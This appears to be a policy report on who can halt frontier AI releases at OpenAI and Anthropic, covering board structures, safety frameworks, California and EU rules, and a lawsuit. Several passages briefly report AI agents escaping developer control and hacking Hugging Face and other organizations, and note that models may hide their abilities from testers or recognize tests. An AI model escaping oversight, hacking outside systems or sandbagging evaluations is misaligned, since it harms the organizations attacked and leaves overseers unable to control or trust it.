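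Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down" and lists several differences.

| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches a Critical level in cyber, biology and chemistry, or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside testers | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
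| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers and safeguards | Does not have the same responsibility |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

OpenAI says the newer framework covers internal models in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack involved that kind of risk, but other dangers from internal models may fall outside the framework. A company has an obvious reason to promise less in a document that regulators can enforce. OpenAI may still stand by its wider promises, but its leadership and the SSC would have to enforce them.

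The older framework also needs updating. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year but last revised it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. That version doesn't mention OpenAI's current structure of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, or the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also planned to revise the framework before any model reached a Critical level, because it did not yet specify the safeguards for such a model. OpenAI promised an update in August 2026 but had not made one when it designated Astra as Critical on September 1.

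Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards for Astra. Without a written standard, the SSC had to judge the safeguards while the company was still deciding what they should be. Improvised safeguards can still be good, and OpenAI held back some of its work while it built them. It has since explained its approach in more detail, most recently in its November post on managing risk from training to release.

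The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a model prevents less harm when criminals can already use an equally dangerous one. But the clause could also speed up a race, because each company can cite the other's lower standards to justify relaxing its own. It runs counter to the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival. The SSC can limit the danger by halting a release even after management has relaxed the thresholds.

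### Members of both boards

The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director not on the company's board. The other members of the SSC therefore had duties to both organizations. Altman sits on both boards, so he helps run the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee him.

The attorneys general tried to limit the conflict. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings, and directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their different duties. The two duties should be the same for safety decisions, because the rule there is that only the mission counts. Even so, directors who have just discussed a sales target may find it hard to ignore that target when they make a safety decision.

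Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. A customer's chief executive may want better models sooner, but also has good reason to worry about unsafe ones. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence. The old voting rule was stricter, at least for directors with a financial stake.

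On September 9, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. At OpenAI, he had helped develop a key method for training language models. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten its makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify. The appointment gives the committee another expert, one who was willing to criticize the company publicly as he joined.

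Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, and the restructuring terms gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who does the same. Christiano would meet that requirement if he stayed off the company's board. But two such directors would still be a small minority of the nonprofit's board.

### Part-time directors and the company's staff

The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time directors. As of early September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, said that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

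The committee could get more help if it asked. The restructuring terms entitle the nonprofit to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees. They also require the company to provide, for free, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The committee could therefore borrow excellent engineers, but they would still depend on the company's managers for pay and promotion.

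The people who supply its information have had a difficult year. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had described the change as streamlining before an initial public offering. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in different groups are now responsible for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says they all report to Jain.

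The new arrangement could bring specialists closer to the engineers who build the models. It could also make dangers that cross subjects harder to notice, such as a model that hides its abilities from testers and is also good at hacking. If Jain is the main person with a view of every danger, the SSC depends heavily on what she knows and passes on.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote to the SSC soon afterward. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their former colleagues no longer knew what the company allowed. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which the SSC was overseeing. The letter gives only the researchers' side.

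Outside experts may provide some of what is missing. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would send assessors to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

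### What counts as a safety decision

OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the SSC's approval right, or a September 2024 board document that describes the scope of the committee's authority. The attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the SSC's members do in that role, so when a question reaches the committee, its members may consider only the mission. If managers treat the same question as an ordinary product decision, they may be able to weigh profit as well, and the committee may never hear about it. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the SSC had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

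It is also unclear whether the committee can halt training or testing. The committee oversees the company's safety practices in developing models and can require measures to reduce a risk, which might include pausing a test. But the published terms mention halting only releases. By early September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone told the committee about the agents that escaped in May and June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

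### OpenAI's case for the structure

OpenAI argues that it needs a great deal of money to pursue its mission, and that the new structure raises that money without the nonprofit giving up control. If the nonprofit could not afford to train leading models, it would have none to veto, and less careful companies might build AGI instead. The nonprofit has also become one of the richest charities in the world. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI says the stake and the right to more shares put the nonprofit in line to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". The nonprofit has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and protect society against risks from AI.

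The nonprofit planned to spend only about $1 billion of this money in the first year. Whether the public is better off than under the old profit caps depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit now gets 26 percent from the first dollar, but has lost its claim to everything above the caps. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or of the nonprofit's right to more shares, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two arrangements.

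The stake also gives the nonprofit a reason to want models released quickly. If holding back a model lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion, twice what it planned to give away in a year. Kolter and Christiano would not personally lose that money, and their duty is to the mission, but they might reasonably think about the cures the money could have paid for. The SSC is independent of outside investors, but it is part of the nonprofit, which needs OpenAI's shares to do well.

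Not For Private Gain raises a particular concern about the nonprofit's right to more shares, which depends on OpenAI's share price rising at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17 percent a year. A delay of a few weeks would rarely decide whether OpenAI reaches that target, so this incentive should have little effect on most releases. It could matter more if the SSC were considering a pause of several years, or if the deadline were close.

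### The mission report and a sale of shares

The attorneys general also required the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. The first was due in late October 2026. OpenAI could use these reports to show how well the veto works by disclosing how often the SSC delayed a model, what staff it had, and when managers told it about serious incidents. The reports could leave out technical details that might help attackers.

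OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A sale wouldn't necessarily weaken the nonprofit's control, because the nonprofit owns the special class of stock used to elect directors, and the company can't create a competing class without the nonprofit's approval. The two-thirds vote needed to remove a director would be even harder to get with thousands of new shareholders.

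But public trading would make the cost of a veto more visible. If the SSC halted a major release and OpenAI's shares fell 4 percent that afternoon, the nonprofit would be about $8 billion poorer on paper, and its directors would read about the loss the next morning. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights will survive a sale. Publishing the contract would let investors see those rights before they buy, including whether a major release requires the committee's consent.

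## Who can stop a release at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. It has less direct power over releases than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because it doesn't normally vote on whether to release a model. Anthropic's chief executive and one other official decide that, and they need the trust's consent only when they rely on a particular argument. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept the trust but gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

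### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, defines the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

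| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The LTBT | Election of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
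| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote decides shareholder resolutions and three of the seven board seats. The founders keep 50.1 percent of that vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the co-founders' Class A shares together make up roughly a tenth of the company.

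The founders have to vote their special share as a group. If a majority of them can't agree on a vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Seven founders who all vote on a yes-or-no question will always produce a majority. If one left and the other six divided evenly, the Class A shareholders would decide.

Founder control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at Anthropic. The board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in a year, so a hostile buyer would need more than a year to take control of it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once founder control ends.

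### The seventh director

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees hold no equity and are independent of its management and investors. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving notice to the board's nominating committee.

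Anthropic designed the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors through special stock, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

The trust can fill only three of those four seats by itself. It nominates the fourth director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person, according to Ortutay. The founders' share decides the other three seats. If the trust and the founders disagree, each side can count on at most three directors, and the seventh has the deciding vote.

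If the trust wants to stop a model but the founders and the seventh director want to release it, the board votes four to three for release. The trust can replace its own three directors, but that won't change the result. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority".

A Nasdaq rule helped the founders gain this influence. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is a co-founder, the company's president, its board chair and the chief executive's sister. The exemption thus allowed a founder to help reject the trust's most important nominee.

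The seventh director could, however, be the most independent member of the board rather than an ally of the founders. The trust has to nominate the person, and the committee can protect a director whom the trust later wants to remove. Both sides therefore have to accept the director, and neither can easily dismiss them.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, although it had the right to a majority. For about five months, the board was evenly split between three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

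### How others could overrule the trust

Anthropic has always left a way to take away the trust's power. In 2023 the legal scholar John Morley and his co-authors explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, quotes their description of this as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". A body that investors can abolish whenever it becomes too expensive protects safety only while they are willing to accept the expense.

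A supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described a paper comparing Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's. The paper rated Anthropic's structure as the better model, but not as a solution to the tension between mission and money.

The share sale changed who would have to agree to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders could do it if the employees joined them. Outside investors can't win a general vote against the founders, so the main threat to the trust's independence now comes from inside the company.

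That gives employees an unusual role, since they can protect the trust by refusing to side with the founders. But much of their pay comes in shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff quickly united against a board that threatened the value of their company. Employees also lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, so one who resigns in protest and goes to a competitor gives up a vote that might have helped the trust.

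Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the trust might lose its share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. They would keep their wide discretion, but might owe their seats to someone who cared only about profit.

### Who can enforce the trust in court

Outside shareholders can sue if someone breaks the terms of the trust, but few could qualify. According to Sharma, the trust agreement requires an investor or group to hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year before suing and to stay above 10 percent until the case ends. The founders' special share and any shares that trustees own don't count toward the total.

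Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic's stock, but their shares carry no votes. Excluding those shares and the roughly 5 percent in Anthropic's charitable fund, voting shares make up at most about two-thirds of the company. Buying a tenth of the voting shares at the offer price of $83 would cost up to $94 billion. A shareholder needs only $2 million of shares to sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests.

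Someone who bought shares in the public offering could not sue to enforce the trust before November 2027. A group of funds that sued with a combined 11 percent stake would lose its right to continue if one member sold a 2 percent stake during the case. These rules may be good for safety because they prevent short-term traders from using a lawsuit to pressure the trustees, but they also prevent almost everyone else from acting if the trustees neglect their duties.

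The trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the trust separately. If the founders and trustees quietly agreed to ignore one of its terms, an outside shareholder with less than a tenth of the votes could do little about it.

The public can at least read the agreement now. In early October, loops complained that outsiders couldn't check how the trust worked and asked Anthropic to publish the agreement. Anthropic filed it later that month.

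### One release, step by step

Before every release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines how the model could help attackers, for example by finding software flaws. The team's findings may lead Anthropic to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use, but the team can only advise.

Staff also assess the wider dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, requires the company to produce risk reports, which can cover several models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues from a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than staff believe. Claude also reviewed the assessment.

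The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans based on it. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of Anthropic. The chief executive and the officer don't need the trust's approval if they conclude that the model's safeguards make the risk acceptable.

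The board can still step in, because it supervises the chief executive. In October, the members of its safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their board seats. Sharma describes the committee as helping to oversee safety, which is weaker than a right to approve each release.

If the case for release relies heavily on what other companies are doing, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. For example, the chief executive could argue that a model with imperfect safeguards adds little danger because several rivals already sell models that help attackers almost as much.

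A good reason to be stricter about this argument is that small risks add up. If existing models create a 4 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and ten companies each use the same argument to add half a percentage point, the chance rises to 9 percent, even though each company can truthfully say it added little.

The requirement nearly gives the trust a veto, but it also gives management a reason to avoid the argument that triggers it. If the chief executive expects the trustees to refuse, he can try to justify the release by citing the quality of the safeguards instead. Someone has to judge which argument the case for release relies on. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the necessary approvals before going ahead, and how it would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust.

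Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 so that the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. The company needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trustees regularly. These changes make the trustees less dependent on management's account, but an outside review delays a release only if management waits for the result.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. This is true when a risk report needs the trust's approval, but misleading for ordinary releases. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees expressly have no authority over daily management or strategy. They act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

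Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors who would balance profit and the public good "at key junctures". The trust may therefore affect a release mainly by choosing directors carefully months earlier.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of its four members is known mainly for AI safety research, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Expert reviewers can fill some of the gap if the trustees know when to ask for them.

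### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each one required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. In a May 2025 version, Anthropic said that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

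The policy changed much more in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the company's commitment to pause on its own with recommendations for the whole industry, a "roadmap" of safety goals, and regular risk reports. An appendix contains commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic's promises now depend partly on what those competitors do.

Some of the goals were fairly easy to meet. By April, Anthropic had met two, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects. It replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. Such goals may lead to useful research, but missing one doesn't stop a release.

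If a model reached a dangerous level of ability two months before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic's 2023 promise would have required the company to stop for those two months. Under the current policy, management assesses the danger, explains its reasoning and decides whether to wait, and going ahead would no longer break a promise.

Kaplan, who is also the company's chief science officer, defended the change by arguing that it does not help for one company to pause if its rivals keep advancing. The example of two companies whose models had the same fault supports his argument, because the public was no safer when only one of them waited.

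Critics replied that the policy was meant to resist exactly this pressure. They argued that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled employees saying that the policy was "very much such an explicit commitment" and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Critics also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who defended the revision, had earlier written a report in favor of "if-then commitments", in which a company promises in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

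Kaplan's argument applies best when rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic's model is the most capable in the world, holding it back reduces the danger, at least until someone catches up. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its own. If a written policy can spread that widely, a pause might influence other companies too.

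Anthropic has continued to hold back voluntarily. It restricted Mythos within two months of dropping the promise. In October, Mowshowitz read the company's filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but in November it unilaterally delayed its next training run. These decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders object less to pausing alone than to promising it in advance, and that they want to judge each case as it arises. This lets them avoid an expensive pause that would achieve nothing, but it also means that outsiders can no longer insist on a pause when one would be useful.

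The revision also showed that the original promise could do little to bind Anthropic, which wrote the policy and could rewrite it. The company revised it four more times between February and July 2026. The trust's right to approve some risk reports comes from the same voluntary policy. If that right became inconvenient, management could remove it more easily than one written into the charter.

### Does founder control protect safety?

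The case for founder control is that investors can't punish the founders for being careful. If a three-month delay angered every other shareholder and they all voted for new directors, they would still lose by at least 50.1 to 49.9 percent. According to Anthropic's filing, as KSL quotes it, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety.

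Special voting rights for founders are fairly common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. These returns may reassure investors, but they don't measure how carefully such companies treat the public.

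The opposing view is that Anthropic has left safety to people with a great deal of money at stake. At $83 a share, each co-founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 4 percent would cost each of them about $800 million. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but warns that it also concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments may shape Claude for years.

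All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity. A founder who does so would keep about $4 billion and would lose $160 million, instead of $800 million, from the same fall in price. The pledge therefore reduces the personal incentive to hurry by four-fifths, though a founder may also care about how much the chosen charities receive.

A founder can give away shares without giving up power. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could donate 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how the special share votes. Rijo found that two charities holding Anthropic stock have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei. A founder with many votes and few shares would have less reason to put profit first, but could still rush a release to beat a rival or because they trusted nobody else to build AI safely. The other shareholders could not stop them.

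In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), an interview about the filing, Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard Law School professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In earlier work, he and his colleague Lucian Bebchuk argued that company leaders have little incentive to protect other people at shareholders' expense, so giving them more discretion to do so achieves little. That criticism applies to Anthropic's founders, who have wide discretion and large holdings, but much less to the trustees, who have no shares. However, the trustees can't normally decide on a release.

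Gadinis thinks the share sale itself could help, because investors in a listed company ask many questions and he expects Anthropic to disclose more to earn their trust. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, who worries about competition, told Ortutay that open-source Chinese models may answer requests that American ones refuse, and wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would then "start to rethink some of those guardrails". Founder control gives little protection against such competition, because customers can leave however the founders vote. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expected the listing to put more pressure on the structure.

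Business partners can apply pressure through contracts even though their shares carry no votes. Rijo reports that Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets. A long release delay could cause Anthropic to miss such a target and lose money it had counted on. Zinner reports that about $10 billion of Google's promised financing still depended on conditions after Google bought shares in November. Anthropic could easily do without that sum now, but losing it would be harder if the company had spent its reserves.

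## Checks from outside the company

As members of OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley used its formal power to dismiss the company's chief executive. Six months after leaving the board, they argued in The Economist that such powers were not enough (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). They thought OpenAI's experiment in governing itself had failed, and that profit incentives would make self-government unreliable at any private company developing advanced AI. They wanted governments to build effective rules.

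A stronger version of the argument is that no internal structure can stop an unsafe release if enough money is at stake. This is hard to refute, because whenever a structure works, someone can reply that the sum wasn't large enough. A claim that is easier to test is that the pressure grows with a company's value while the structure stays the same. Investors valued OpenAI at $29 billion in April 2023 and $852 billion three years later. A delay that lowered its value by 1 percent would have cost its owners $290 million at the first valuation and $8.5 billion at the second.

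The events of November 2023 only partly support Toner and McCauley. Staff and Microsoft helped to undo the board's decision, but the directors had prepared it badly and it wasn't about a dangerous model. Since then, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed, and its chair says nobody pushed back. Caputo (2024) made a less sweeping claim in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, that teams working for the public good inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. An internal body might therefore work if management couldn't control it. But OpenAI's committee gets some of its independence from written terms that two attorneys general insisted on.

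Different outside checks address different parts of the argument about profit. Fines and lawsuits make the company pay more of the cost of its mistakes. Limits that bind every company lower the cost of delay, because rivals have to wait too. Evaluators and whistleblowers don't directly change either cost, but they give regulators and directors information that doesn't come from management.

### California's fines

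California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report on their models before release, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, also requires them to send the office confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries cover some of the risks that a release review misses. The law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests.

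The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or report, breaking its own framework, or making false statements about catastrophic risk. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. If a six-week hold would cost a company $500 million, waiting would cost as much as the maximum penalty for 500 violations. Bad publicity may deter a company more than the fine.

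Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and added an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies may therefore not have to report some near misses, even though these could warn regulators of a danger before it causes harm.

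SB 53 can't stop a release. A company that writes a permissive framework, publishes it and follows it has complied. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development. This is a reasonable defense if legislators do use the evidence, but for now the company still decides whether to release a model.

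### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to it.

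Under the safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and promises to go ahead only if its model meets that standard. Officials can challenge the standard, and the company usually has to bring in outside evaluators as well. It normally gives the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

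Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company earning $68 billion a year, the maximum is about $2 billion. A one-in-four chance of that fine is an expected loss of about $500 million, enough to influence a decision about a six-week hold. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

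This is the closest thing to an outside veto now in force, but it covers only the European market, and officials would usually act after a launch. It may not apply to testing. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a Euronews report that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organizations. Legal experts disagreed about whether the act applied.

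Ordinary lawsuits by victims can cost a company more than California's fines. In his November essay, Amodei argued that new AI laws should not weaken this liability, and that obeying them should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability alone is not enough because "the incentives do not line up". This mismatch is clearest for the largest accidents, since no court can collect more than a company has.

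### The suit to halt development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They wrote that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

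The suit relies on California's law against unfair competition, which lets courts order a business to stop an unlawful practice. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are ways of developing AI: using it to improve itself repeatedly, and building AGI or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

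The hacking claim has the strongest basis because breaking into computers is already illegal, though the companies can argue that nobody told their models to do it. Finding an existing law that forbids building AGI is harder. Private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear most hasn't happened.

The complaint quotes the executives' warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". These warnings make it hard for a company to argue that the danger is imaginary. But they concern the long-term future of AI, and a judge would still have to decide whether the next model is too dangerous to build.

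If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five rivals at once. None of them would lose customers to another by obeying, which would remove much of the commercial cost of caution. But the order would hold back safe models as well as unsafe ones. As of the day after the filing, no court had ruled and the companies had not responded.

### Amodei's proposals

In the earlier example of two competing companies, a limit that bound both would have made them richer and safer. Senior staff from several leading AI companies described the same problem in a July 2026 statement, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

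In September, Amodei proposed a plan for a coordinated slowdown, which he calls "pacing". Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and hack, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

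In November, Amodei outlined a law to put much of this into effect. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models too. The law would also require embedded evaluators. Companies could not use a markedly more capable model to help improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period.

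Amodei's law would also let the government block releases, training runs and internal deployments that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would give a full veto to people with no stake in the company's revenue, and it would cover the stages at which the Hugging Face attack happened. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause. The law would restore a similar obligation and extend it to Anthropic's competitors.

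Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. He thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. His group estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The group would prefer a longer wait and a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

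Others think the proposals would barely slow AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but changed that to 85 after Anthropic committed to a wait of only 14 days. Häggström advises stopping AI development altogether, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

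### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

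OpenAI suggests measuring capability by "perplexity", a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put the idea forward a week earlier. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it one in five scores 5. An agreement could forbid anyone to go below 5 until they had proved certain safeguards.

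A limit on how well models predict ordinary text is attractive for an agreement among rival companies because a single number is easy to compare. But developers also train models by trial and reward, which can make a model much better at hacking, and so more dangerous, while its text prediction stays within the limit.

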